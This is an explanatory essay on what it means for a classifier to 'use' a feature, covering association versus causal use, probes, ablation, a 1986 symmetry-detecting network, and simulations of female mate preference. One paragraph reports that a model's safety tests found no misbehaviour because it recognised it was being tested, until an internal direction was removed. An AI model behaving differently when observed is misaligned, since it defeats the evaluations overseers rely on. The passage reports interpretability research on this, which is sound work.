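# What it means for a learned model to use a feature, with examples from face recognition

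## Four different claims behind the word "uses"

A trained classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories by a rule learned from examples. Its builders collect labeled examples, say a hundred thousand photographs of faces labeled "woman" or "man", and an automatic procedure adjusts a large set of numbers inside the program until its answers mostly match the labels. Those numbers make up the rule, but nobody can tell by reading them which properties of a face the rule depends on. Researchers have to find out by experiment, and they report the result in sentences such as "the classifier uses hair length". Such a sentence can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

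Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which compute in layers. The first layer holds the brightness values of the pixels, each later layer computes a new list of numbers from the list before it, and the last layer gives a score for each category. Each position in a list is a unit, and its value for a given image is its activity. An internal direction is a weighted sum of the activities of several units, such as 0.6 times one unit's activity minus 0.8 times another's. Researchers study directions as well as single units because the properties people have names for often don't correspond to single units, as *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) points out.

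A face-recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, rather than sorting faces into fixed categories. Training pushes embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people far apart. To compare a passport photograph with a camera image, the system computes both embeddings, measures their similarity, and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. So the question of whether an output depends on hair or skin may be about a label, a score, or the similarity of two embeddings.

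A feature is a property of the input, such as hair length or skin brightness. Writers on neural networks also use the word for things inside the network, sometimes using both senses in a single paper, as the essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* documents. The essay separates the two senses with a distinction from philosophy. The property in the picture is the content, and the unit or direction that carries information about it is the vehicle. Finding a vehicle for hair length is a separate task from showing that hair length matters for the output.

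### Observing a feature and setting it

Below, y is the model's output and c is the value of a feature. Someone who says the model uses the feature may mean any of the following.

1. Association: over some set of photographs, the output varies together with the feature. In symbols, p(y | c) ≠ p(y).
2. Decodability: a probe, a small separate classifier that someone trains on the network's internal activity, can predict the feature.
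3. Causal use: the output changes when someone changes the feature and leaves everything else as it was. In symbols, p(y | do(c)) ≠ p(y).
4. Mechanism: a stated chain of internal steps carries the effect from the feature to the output, and the statement correctly predicts what happens when someone alters a step.

The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl, whose work on causality supplies most of the vocabulary here. p(y | c) is the probability of an output among the photographs where the feature has the value c. p(y | do(c)) is its probability after setting the feature to c in every photograph, whatever its original value. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two formulas with the activity of a layer in place of the feature.

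Why the two can differ is easiest to see in the averages. Let f be the model's rule and let u stand for all the other features of a face. Then

E[y | c] = Σ f(c, u) p(u | c)

E[y | do(c)] = Σ f(c, u) p(u)

where both sums run over the values of u. The observed average takes the other features as they occur among faces with the value c. The average after an intervention takes them as they occur in the whole collection, because setting one feature by hand breaks its ties to the rest. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, derive this for models in general, and they add a remark that saves much confusion. The causal relation in question runs from the numbers that enter the program to the number that leaves it. Nobody needs a theory of how hair length and gender are related in society in order to ask whether the program's output depends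 on hair length.

Pearl arranges causal questions on three levels. Suppose a gender classifier labels a short-haired woman "man". At the level of association, the question is whether short-haired people get the label "man" more often than others do, which a count over existing photographs can answer. At the level of intervention, the question is whether the label would become more frequent if someone shortened the hair in all the photographs and changed nothing else. A count cannot answer this, because the short-haired people in the collection may also have heavier jaws and more beards, and either could be a confounder that explains the result. At the level of the counterfactual, the question is whether this woman would have been labelled "woman" if her hair had been long. An average over thousands of faces cannot answer this, because hair may matter for most faces and not for hers. Joshi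 and colleagues insist that, in general, evidence from one level does not justify a claim on the level above.

Averages can even hide an effect completely. If half of a set of faces without glasses get the label "woman", and adding glasses flips every label, then half of the faces still get the label "woman", so p(y | do(c)) equals p(y) although every output has changed. A difference between the two probabilities establishes causal use, but equality does not rule it out.

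Classifiers are easier to experiment on than patients in one respect. A doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same day, but anyone with access to a fixed classifier can run it on a photograph and then on an altered copy. The difficult part is making the copy. Long hair covers the ears and casts a shadow on the forehead, so someone who edits a photograph to shorten the hair has to decide whether to expose the ears and remove the shadow as well.

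### Two features and two scores

We can calculate the gap between association and causal use in a hypothetical collection of face photographs. Each face is described by two numbers, hair length h and skin brightness s. Both are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation in this collection is 0.8.

The first model's score is h. Skin brightness, s, does not appear in the formula, so brightening the skin in every face without changing the hair would leave every score the same. But the score has a correlation of 0.8 with skin brightness, and if the relation is linear, faces with s = 1 have an average score of 0.8. An auditor who had only the scores and skin measurements would conclude that skin matters a good deal.

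Now consider a model whose score is h − 0.8s. Its covariance with s is 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, so the score and s are uncorrelated. Faces with s = 1 have an average hair length of 0.8, so the two terms cancel on average. The same happens at every other value of s, so the auditor would find nothing. But raising s by 1 while holding h fixed lowers the score by 0.8. The score's variance is 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36 and its standard deviation is 0.6, so this is a large drop of one and a third standard deviations.

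| Score | Correlation with s | Change when s rises by 1 and h stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h | 0.8 | 0 |
| h − 0.8s | 0 | −0.8 |

Association is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for causal use. Both points have counterparts in the literature. Janzing and colleagues consider a model with two inputs that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with probability one half. The model copies the first input and doesn't use the second. Observing a 1 in the second input raises the expected output from one half to 1, but setting that input to 1 leaves the expected output at one half. They use this example to criticize a version of the Shapley value, a method for dividing a model's output among its inputs, that relies on observed averages. When both inputs are 1, this version gives half of the credit to the unused input.

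Training can easily produce a score like h − 0.8s. Suppose a model has to estimate how bright someone's skin is from a photograph. The brightness of the cheek depends on both the skin and the lighting, while the brightness of the white wall behind the person depends only on the lighting. A good rule subtracts the wall's brightness from the cheek's. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple algebraic version, in which one measurement is the signal plus a disturbance, another is the disturbance alone, and their difference recovers the signal perfectly. Statisticians call the second measurement a suppressor variable. The wall's brightness has no association with the skin's brightness or with the model's estimate, yet darkening the wall in the image would change the estimate.

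Researchers disagree about such cases. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) treats a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the correct answer, and on that basis *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticizes several popular methods for assigning importance to suppressors. That criticism is fair if the goal is to learn which measurements carry information about the answer. But the methods are right if the goal is to learn what the model uses, since the wall does affect the output. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* and argue that the choice depends on the application.

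*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a more troublesome objection from Aas, Jullum and Løland, that setting one feature to a new value tests the model on inputs that never occur. In the two-feature example, hair length among faces with s = 2 averages 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so a face with s = 2 and h = −2 is six standard deviations below the mean. Training did nothing to constrain the model's output for such a face. The objection limits which interventions are informative, but it does not make intervention the wrong test of causal use. A face with s = 1 and h = 0 is only mildly unusual, so its score is still informative.

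### Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

An intervention that has no effect can also mislead. For example, a classifier might give the label "woman" if the hair is long or the person wears earrings. In a photograph with both, removing only the earrings leaves the label unchanged, and so does shortening only the hair. The label changes only when both features are gone. Each feature is sufficient for the label, meaning that its presence guarantees the label whatever else is in the picture. Neither is necessary, since the label can occur without it, so the two are redundant in this photograph. If the rule had required both long hair and earrings, each would have been necessary and neither sufficient, and removing either one would have changed the label.

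Whether the classifier uses earrings depends on the definition of causation. On David Lewis's definition, which Mueller and colleagues quote, an effect depends on a cause only if the effect would not have occurred without it. By that standard, the label of this photograph depends on neither feature alone. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, by Millière and Buckner, gives a more permissive definition from the philosophy of science: one thing directly causes another if some possible intervention on the first changes the second while all other variables stay fixed. Removing earrings from a short-haired person changes the label, so by this definition the classifier does use earrings, though they don't decide the label in every picture. The permissive definition suits claims about a model, while Lewis's suits claims about one output. Under either definition, a test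 that removes one feature at a time can miss two features when either one is enough to produce the label.

The same problem arises with parts of a network. Millière and Buckner note that many attention heads in language models (components that combine information from different words) can be removed without much visible loss of performance, which suggests that other heads compensate for them. When replacing the activity of some components changes a model's behaviour, researchers often call those components "the mechanism". According to Joshi and colleagues, the experiment shows only that intervening on these components is enough to change the output under the tested conditions. Calling them "the" mechanism also implies that the behaviour would fail without them and that no other set of components would produce it, and both claims need further experiments.

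### What goes on inside

The two-feature example also shows that a feature can be decodable without being used. Suppose a small network has two units, one whose activity equals h and one whose activity equals s, and its output copies the first. A probe can predict skin brightness perfectly from the second unit, although nothing downstream depends on that unit. It can also predict skin brightness fairly well, with a correlation of 0.8, from the first unit, which does determine the output. Skin brightness has no effect on the output in either case. Millière and Buckner compare this kind of decoding to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that would be no reason to think that the pond represents the word.

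Causal use, in turn, does not determine the mechanism. Two networks can compute the score h − 0.8s by different routes. One keeps h and s in separate units and subtracts at the end, while the other mixes them in its first layer and passes on a single number. Both give every photograph the same score, so experiments on photographs can't tell them apart, but experiments on the units can. Setting the first network's skin unit to 0 changes the score to h. The second network has no separate skin unit, and overwriting its one unit removes the influence of both h and s.

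Mueller and colleagues define a mechanism as a causal chain from a cause to an effect and call the intermediate steps mediators. They measure a mediator's importance by its indirect effect, which is the difference between the output on a normal run and the output when the mediator is set to some other value. A mechanistic explanation in Millière and Buckner's sense has to identify the mediators with large effects and also describe how the parts interact and how their organisation produces the behaviour.

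### Testing a model and training another one

Another experiment is to remove a feature from all the training photographs, train a new model and compare the two models' accuracies. Even if the new model is just as accurate, the old one may have used the feature, because retraining only shows what a model could learn without it. Suppose that the right answer is h and that the original model's score is also h. If someone deletes the hair from the data and trains again, the best available rule is 0.8s, which still has a correlation of 0.8 with the right answer. The new model depends entirely on s, which had no effect on the old one. The more closely a substitute tracks the deleted feature, the more accurate the new model will be.

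*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes retraining because a photograph with blacked-out pixels resembles nothing in the training set, so accuracy may fall because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because information was lost. Training a new model on blacked-out pictures removes this problem. In a check on artificial data with 16 features, 4 of them informative, the retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features began to be removed. Retraining is a sound way to find out where the information lies in the data. But the retrained model is a surrogate, as *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) objects, and findings about it may not hold for the original.

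A test of the original model has to leave its parameters unchanged. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines a measure that does this, model reliance, as the fixed model's error after one variable is scrambled across the data set, divided by its error before. The scrambling removes any information the variable carried. A ratio of 1 means that the model's accuracy does not rely on the variable. Scrambling hair lengths will create some odd combinations of hair and skin, so the objection about inputs that never occur applies here too.

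### When a network represents a feature

Researchers often prefer to say that a network "represents" a feature, a claim that requires more evidence than a successful probe. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding sets out three criteria that a pattern of internal activity must meet to represent a property, and proposes a test for each.

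The first is that the activity must carry information about the property, which a successful probe establishes. The second is that the system must use that information to perform its task. To test this, the experimenter alters the activity so that probes become less certain about the property while probes for other properties give the same answers as before. Performance should then get worse in a way that fits the property. In an example Harding credits to a referee, a language model that has lost the information about whether a subject is singular or plural should be equally likely to produce "is" or "are". A confident switch to "was" would also be an error, but it would not show that the model had lost that information.

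The third criterion, misrepresentation, requires that the activity can represent the property incorrectly. For example, a gender classifier might mislabel a man in a dark hood while a probe reads "long hair" from its internal activity. If shifting the activity towards "short hair", without disturbing anything else, improves the label, then what the network represented explains the error. Knowing only that hair length is decodable would not provide this explanation.

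Harding does not present the three criteria as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions, since philosophical theories of representation spell them out differently. The tests are also ideals, because nobody can check every probe that might stand in for how later layers decode the activity, or hold constant every other property the same units carry. An actual experiment therefore supports a claim of representation only to some degree.

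### Claims that outrun their evidence

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers that interpret the internals of models. For each claim, they compared the level of Pearl's hierarchy that the method could reach with the level that the wording suggested. Training a probe counted as association, the lowest level, and ablation as intervention, the middle level. Wording such as "correlates with" put a claim at the lowest level, "mediates" at the middle level, and "encodes", "represents" or "uses X to do Y" at the highest. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5 per cent had wording above the level of their method, and 12.4 per cent were two levels above it.

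These figures are less certain than they look. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original classifications under human oversight. Seven language models then repeated them, and their agreement on the level of the wording was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The coding rules also placed a cautious "may encode" on the same level as "encodes". When the researchers reclassified 12 claims that exceeded their evidence only through conventional phrasing, the share fell to 47 per cent. They warn against reading the result as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable. The result does support the more modest point that a reader cannot infer from the verb which experiment someone ran.

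These distinctions may not matter as long as the methods work. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes roughly that view. It gives up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks and instead judges methods by their success on proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for the real goal. Its leading example comes from Anthropic, whose safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misbehaviour because the model had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted an internal direction associated with this ability, the model misbehaved at a rate of roughly 8 per cent. They learned something important without proving that the direction was the only one carrying the ability, or that it carried nothing else.

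Joshi and colleagues do not deny such successes, but they argue that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would lead to success on the proxy and failure at the real goal. They cite edits to language models that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on data unlike their training data. Both sides cite the same disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. The team at Google DeepMind had expected probes built on these directions to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that they mostly did not. The team concludes that it should have turned to proxy tasks sooner, while Joshi and colleagues argue that the training data did not determine which directions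 would carry over.

Whether a score passes a proxy task can depend on the population, as the two earlier scores show. Suppose the task is to find a score that has no correlation with skin brightness. In the original collection, h − 0.8s passes and h fails. In a population where hair length and skin brightness are unrelated, h passes and h − 0.8s fails, with a correlation of about −0.62. The effect of changing skin brightness alone is the same in both populations, 0 for h and −0.8 for h − 0.8s. A pragmatist can fairly reply that a better proxy would have included the second population. Joshi and colleagues grant that such broad testing partly solves the problem, and that their own framework has not yet been shown to predict failures in advance.

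## A small network whose symmetry detection can be read from its weights

A claim about mechanism is easiest to check in a network small enough to test on every possible input. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained such a network to detect mirror symmetry in a row of six inputs, each either 0 or 1. A row is symmetric if the first input equals the sixth, the second equals the fifth and the third equals the fourth. For example, 101101 is symmetric and 101100 is not. The left half of a symmetric pattern determines the right half, so only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 64 possible patterns are symmetric.

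The six inputs feed two hidden units, which feed one output unit. A hidden unit lies between input and output, and the task does not specify what its activity should be. Each hidden or output unit multiplies the activities it receives by weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total x through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−x). The result is close to 0 for a very negative total and close to 1 for a very positive one. Fourteen weights and three biases describe the whole network.

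A network with its inputs connected directly to its output could not detect symmetry. Any single input is active in 4 of the 8 symmetric patterns and in 28 of the 56 asymmetric ones, so by itself it carries no evidence about symmetry. Rumelhart and colleagues cite an earlier book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert for a formal proof, but four patterns are enough to see the problem. If some weighted sum of the inputs were above a threshold for every symmetric pattern and below it for every asymmetric one, the sums for 000000 and 100001 would add up to more than twice the threshold, and the sums for 100000 and 000001 to less. But both totals equal the first weight plus the sixth, so no such weights exist.

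Training started from random weights between −0.3 and 0.3. (If the two hidden units had started with identical weights, they would have received identical changes and stayed the same.) In each sweep the researchers ran all 64 patterns and computed the error E, which is half the sum of the squared differences between the actual and desired outputs. Back-propagation then works backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus, to find how E would change with each weight w. After sweep t, each weight changed by

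Δw(t) = −0.1 ∂E/∂w + 0.9 Δw(t − 1)

where the second term carries over most of the previous change and speeds up learning. The network needed 1,425 sweeps.

### Reading the solution

The trained network had these weights from the inputs to its hidden units, here labelled A and B:

| Input position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight to A | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
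| Weight to B | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

Mirrored positions have weights of equal size and opposite sign. If x₁ to x₆ are the inputs, the weighted sum that reaches A is therefore

14.2(x₁ − x₆) − 3.6(x₂ − x₅) + 7.2(x₃ − x₄)

and B receives almost exactly the negative of this. Both hidden units have a negative bias, so a sum of zero leaves them off. The output unit has a bias of 6.4 and a weight of −8.8 from each hidden unit. It is on when both hidden units are off, and either hidden unit can turn it off.

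For the symmetric pattern 101101, unit A receives 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0, and B also receives 0. If we count a unit that is off as exactly 0, the output unit's total is 6.4 and its activity is 0.998. The real value is somewhat lower because the logistic function never quite reaches 0. If the last input changes to give 101100, unit A receives 14.2 and comes on, while B receives −14.2 and stays off. The output unit's total falls to 6.4 − 8.8 = −2.4, and its activity falls to 0.08.

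Symmetric patterns therefore give a sum of zero, but detecting symmetry also requires a nonzero sum for every asymmetric pattern. Each difference in the formula is −1, 0 or 1. If the outer pair differs, it contributes 14.2 or −14.2, and the other two pairs can offset at most 7.2 + 3.6 = 10.8 of that. If the outer pair matches and the inner pair differs, the inner pair contributes 7.2 or −7.2, and the remaining pair can offset at most 3.6. If only the second and fifth inputs differ, the sum is 3.6 or −3.6. So the sum is zero only when all three pairs match.

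The sizes 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2 are close to the ratio 1:2:4, the place values of a three-digit binary number. Rumelhart and colleagues explain that with this ratio, each of the eight possible patterns in one half of the input sends a different amount to the hidden unit, so only its mirror image in the other half can balance it. In units of 3.6, the left half contributes roughly −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. If every left-hand weight were instead 1 and every right-hand weight −1, the asymmetric pattern 100010 would also give zero.

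The hidden biases must be moderately negative. The output exceeds one half as long as the activities of A and B add up to less than 6.4/8.8, or about 0.73. On a symmetric pattern, the biases must keep the sum below that level. The hardest asymmetric pattern for A is 110100, which gives it an input of only 14.2 − 3.6 − 7.2 = 3.4 before its bias is added, and its activity must still exceed 0.73. If the two biases are equal, they must therefore lie between about −2.4 and −0.6.

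### Other weights that do the same job

In a longer report on the same work, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams describe a second network, trained for 1,208 sweeps, whose weights have sizes of about 3.2, 6.3 and 12.6 from the outside in. The ratio is again 1:2:4, but this time the inner pair has the largest weights. The order doesn't matter, because the task treats the three pairs alike. The researchers also tried rows of other lengths and found, to their surprise, that two hidden units were always enough. They had not thought of so economical a solution themselves. (The book version of the report, *Learning Internal Representations*, contains a slip that may confuse readers. Its text has an active hidden unit turning the output on, although the weights of −9.4 in its own diagram turn the output off.)

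The sizes don't even need to be in the ratio 1:2:4. The ratio 2:3:4 would also work, since no two sizes are equal and no two add up to the third. An informal replication, cybertronai's *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, trained the network from 30 random starts, with inputs of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Twenty runs ended with every pattern correct. Of those, 17 had the 1:2:4 ratio in some order and three had a different arrangement, so perfect performance on all 64 patterns evidently does not determine the weights. The proportions may not carry over to the 1986 network, because the settings differed from the original ones and nobody has refereed the results.

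Four of the ten unsuccessful runs stalled at 87.5 per cent accuracy. A network that labels every pattern asymmetric reaches this figure, because 56 of the 64 patterns are asymmetric. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network responds to symmetry at all.

### Switching off one hidden unit

The 1986 letter reports no ablation, but an idealised version of the network is simple enough to ablate by hand. Let the sizes be exactly 1, 2 and 4, let every unit be either 0 or 1, and define

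S = 4(x₁ − x₆) − (x₂ − x₅) + 2(x₃ − x₄)

Unit A is on when S is positive, and unit B is on when S is negative. The network outputs "symmetric" when both are off. Reversing a pattern from left to right changes the sign of S, so 28 of the 56 asymmetric patterns turn on A and the other 28 turn on B.

If B is held at 0, the network still correctly labels the 8 symmetric patterns and the 28 asymmetric patterns that turn on A. The other 28 asymmetric patterns leave both units off, so the network labels them "symmetric". It therefore gets 36 of 64 answers correct, or 56 per cent.

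The weights also predict which 28 patterns fail, because the mismatched pair with the largest weight determines the sign of S. Sixteen of the failures have x₁ = 0 and x₆ = 1. Another eight have a matching outer pair, but x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 1. In the last four, only the second and fifth inputs differ, with x₂ = 1 and x₅ = 0. The damaged network labels 100000 correctly and its mirror image 000001 incorrectly, although the two are equally asymmetric. Each hidden unit responds to half of the asymmetric patterns and the output combines them, so neither unit is an asymmetry detector by itself.

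Other interventions give quite different accuracies:

| Change to the idealised network | Patterns labelled symmetric | Correct answers out of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 64 |
| One hidden unit held at 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Both hidden units held at 0 | 64 | 8 |
| One hidden unit held at 1 | 0 | 56 |
| Inputs 2 and 5 disconnected | 16 | 56 |

Holding a hidden unit at 1 makes the network give the same answer to every pattern, yet 56 answers stay correct. Disconnecting the second and fifth inputs also leaves 56 correct, but the network still compares the other two pairs, and its eight errors are the asymmetric patterns in which only the disconnected pair differs. Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish these two kinds of damage. Holding a unit at 0 leaves fewer correct answers than holding it at 1, so the size of the loss depends on the replacement value as well as on what the unit does.

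### Even counts as a rival cue

Someone who saw only the network's outputs might propose that it responds to the number of active inputs. Every symmetric pattern has an even number of active inputs, because each one has an active partner. A network that labelled a pattern symmetric whenever the count was even would correctly classify all 8 symmetric patterns and the 32 patterns with an odd count.

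The two rules disagree only on asymmetric patterns with an even number of active inputs. A pair whose inputs differ contributes one active input, and a matching pair contributes none or two, so the count is even when an even number of pairs differ. In an asymmetric pattern, that number must be two. There are three ways to choose the two pairs, four ways to arrange the active inputs within them and two possible values for the matching pair, which makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 patterns.

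A careful experimenter could easily miss all of them, because the obvious controlled test alters one input of a symmetric pattern, as in the change from 101101 to 101100 above. Altering one input always turns an even count into an odd one, so the label changes under both rules. The count therefore remains a confounder however many such pairs the experimenter tries. It is better to compare 101101 with 101110, which also has four active inputs. In the trained network, A receives 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 + 3.6 = 17.8 from the second pattern and turns the output off, whereas the even-count rule would label that pattern symmetric. Changing 101110 to 101100 then makes the count odd but leaves the pattern asymmetric, and the output stays off.

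One such pattern is enough to show that the network doesn't follow the even-count rule. Showing that it follows the symmetry rule requires testing all the patterns, because a third rule might agree with symmetry on that one pattern but differ on others. There are only 64 patterns, so anyone can test them all.

Being easy to put into words doesn't make the even-count rule a likely shortcut. Liu's *reading perceptron book* sets out Minsky and Papert's proof that a network with one layer of threshold units between input and output can't tell odd counts from even ones unless at least one of those units receives every input. Detecting symmetry about a known centre doesn't require such a unit, since each intermediate unit can receive just two mirrored positions. In the trained network, though, both hidden units are connected to all six inputs.

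### Why this supports a claim of mechanism

The weights show every step from the inputs to the output, and we can use them to predict which answers change when someone alters a step. Joshi and colleagues object to calling a few components "the" mechanism because other components might do the same work. That objection doesn't apply here, because every path from input to output runs through A or B.

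The claim is still limited, because no experiment on the network's units could favour one of two descriptions of the sum S over the other. We can describe S as comparing three mirrored pairs, or as turning each half into a number and subtracting one from the other. Both descriptions are the same formula with its terms in a different order, and the network has no unit for the difference within a pair or for the value of a half.

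Few networks allow this kind of analysis. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, which is too many to test. The solution also scales badly, because the largest weight doubles with every extra pair of inputs. For a row of 100 inputs, it would be 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion, times the smallest. The network also depends on a fixed centre. Liu describes a construction by Minsky and Papert that detects symmetry anywhere along an unlimited line, but its weights have to grow even faster, roughly as the square of a factorial.

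The network was also easier to interpret because it had only two hidden units. *Learning Internal Representations* notes that hidden units usually have no simple interpretation, especially when a network has more of them than it needs, because the information lies in the pattern of activity across many units. In a large network, an experimenter who ablates some units can seldom predict exactly which inputs the network will get wrong.

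The training data were just as unusual, because they contained every possible pattern with its correct label. Only symmetry could predict all the labels. If every asymmetric example had been made by changing one input of a symmetric pattern, the even-count rule would also have fitted the training data perfectly, and a low training error would not have shown which rule the network had learned. The same doubt applies to any network that researchers describe as preferring symmetry, if its training or test patterns leave out the cases where symmetry and a rival cue predict different labels.

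## Networks that appeared to prefer symmetry and size

In the 1990s, biologists used small neural networks as stand-ins for the eyes and brains of female animals to study why females of many species choose males with symmetrical markings, bright colours or very long tails. Some of the simulated females responded most strongly to such ornaments although nobody had rewarded them for doing so. Other researchers then rebuilt two of the simulations, changed details of the training and got different results.

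One explanation for a preference for symmetry is that it is a sign of quality. The two sides of an animal develop from the same genes, so small random differences between them, known as fluctuating asymmetry, may show how badly stress disturbed its development. A female who chose a symmetrical male would then tend to get a sturdy one. The rival explanation is a sensory bias: the female's visual system evolved to recognise things and happens to respond strongly to symmetry. Males evolve to exploit this response, even though their symmetry gives her no useful information about them.

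Watching which males the females choose does not easily distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a preference for symmetrical males. Experimenters have reported this preference in barn swallows and zebra finches, but have failed to find it in other cases. A preference for asymmetrical males would be more informative, since a bias towards symmetry could not produce it, though some other pressure might have overridden such a bias. A simulation can show whether learning to recognise a mate is enough to create a preference, but not why real females choose as they do.

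### Longer tails

The work on size came first. Enquist and Arak (1993), in *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, argued that recognition mechanisms have inevitable biases, and that these may be enough to explain exaggerated male ornaments. Their simulated female was a network with a retina of 6 by 6 cells, ten hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to accept a crude image of a bird with a tail two squares long, which stood for a male of the right species, and to reject a similar image with a tail one square long. The trained network responded more strongly to some new images of birds with even longer tails than to the image it had learned to accept. Researchers in animal behaviour call such an image a supernormal stimulus. They call the general pattern a peak shift, meaning that the strongest response moves from the trained image in the direction away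 from the rejected one.

Kamo (2000), in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, describes an attempt with Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa to reproduce this. They used the same network structure and a genetic algorithm, a training procedure modelled on natural selection. They started with 20 networks with random weights. In each generation, they showed every network 50 images of the right species, 50 of the wrong one and 50 drawn from a fixed set of 20 random patterns. A network gained a point for accepting a male of the right species and lost one for accepting anything else. They made two copies of each of the ten highest-scoring networks for the next generation, with random changes to about a tenth of the weights, and discarded the other ten.

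After 10,000 generations, the networks accepted the right species 98.1 per cent of the time and the wrong one 2.6 per cent. They often accepted a bird with a tail three squares long, but reliably less often than one with a tail of two. The researchers also tried fractional lengths, such as a tail of 1.75 with a grey square at the end, and the networks still responded most strongly to a tail of exactly two.

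A longer tail also means more filled squares, which is a confounder. The short-tailed bird can appear on the retina in 16 ways and the long-tailed one in 48, which is consistent with a plus sign made of five squares and the same plus sign with a sixth square added to one arm. If the random patterns all had very few filled squares, a network could get every answer right by accepting any image with at least six. Kamo and his colleagues therefore used random patterns with between five and eight filled squares. When they used random patterns with only two, the networks accepted a bird with lengthened wings about as often as the right species. We would expect this if the number of filled squares had some influence, but the experiment did not vary that number by itself.

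Kamo's preface calls the 1993 result completely wrong. The chapter itself is more careful, saying that the earlier networks may not have been fully trained and that the 1993 letter did not describe the training in enough detail for anyone to repeat it exactly. The chapter's version is better supported, because one training procedure that produces no peak shift shows that the bias is not inevitable, but does not rule out that other procedures produce it.

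Kamo's explanation of the missing shift is also less convincing than the measurements. He suggests that training creates a hump of acceptance around length two and a hump of rejection around length one, and that the response is the first minus the second, much as the psychologist Kenneth Spence had proposed in 1937. But subtracting one smooth hump from another usually does shift the peak. For example, let the response to a tail of length x be

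exp(−(x − 2)²/2) − 0.5 exp(−(x − 1)²/2)

This is 0.70 at length two and 0.54 at length three, so a test with whole squares would show no supernormal stimulus. But the maximum is 0.74, at a length of about 2.3. The maximum would stay at two only if the rejection had died away by that length or the acceptance curve came to a sharp point there. The test with grey squares is therefore the important one. It showed no shift, but the acceptance rate was 98.1 per cent, which leaves little room for anything to score higher, so a small shift could have gone unnoticed.

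### Symmetry as a by-product of recognition

In 1994, *Nature* published two simulations of symmetry in the same issue, one by Enquist and Arak and one by Rufus Johnstone of Cambridge University. Down To Earth's *Body balance* (1995), a magazine summary, reports that Johnstone trained a network to recognise males from their tails, and that it responded most strongly to the most symmetrical tails and more strongly to longer ones. When one tail was longer and another more symmetrical, it responded more strongly to whichever had the larger advantage.

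A network can respond more strongly to symmetrical tails without comparing their two sides. Suppose that half of the males in the training set have a left feather of length 5 and a right feather of length 3, and the other half have the reverse. Let the response to a new male be the sum of its similarities to these two types, where the similarity at distance d is exp(−d²/8). A male with two feathers of length 4 then scores 1.56, although no such male appeared in training, while the training males score 1.37. The symmetrical male scores higher because he is the average of the two types and therefore close to both.

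Closeness to the average is a confounder whenever deviations to the left and to the right are equally common. Training on males whose left feather is always longer, say 5 and 3 for half of them and 7 and 5 for the rest, removes this confounder. An asymmetrical male with feathers of 6 and 4 then scores 1.56, while a symmetrical one with two feathers of 5 scores 1.21. A network that responded to symmetry itself would still give the symmetrical male a higher score.

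Enquist and Arak's 1994 simulation differed from both of these because the male's ornament evolved along with the network. Enquist and Arak called the ornament the signal. It was a 5 by 5 grid of coloured squares, which the network had to tell from other patterns at any position on the retina and in any orientation. The network and the signal both started random, and the procedure kept changes to the network that improved recognition and changes to the signal that made it easier to recognise. The signals became bright and markedly symmetrical. Enquist and Arak concluded that symmetry may evolve as a by-product of the need to recognise objects in any position and orientation, even if it carries no information about the male.

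### Finer rotations

Bullock and Cliff (1996), in *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*, rebuilt this simulation at the University of Sussex. The retina had 7 by 7 cells, each with a receptor for red, green and blue, which makes 147 inputs. These fed 15 hidden units and one output unit that answered yes or no. The signal could fall in nine positions and four orientations, 90 degrees apart, so one assessment took 36 presentations. In each of them the network also had to reject three other patterns, one white, one black and one random. The score for a network and signal together was

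the average over presentations of [P(yes to the signal) − average P(yes to the three other patterns)]

where P is the probability of a yes, given a small random disturbance in the output unit. A perfect score is 1. The program tried 50 random changes to the network, one after another, and kept any that raised the score. It then did the same for the signal, and repeated the whole cycle 100 times.

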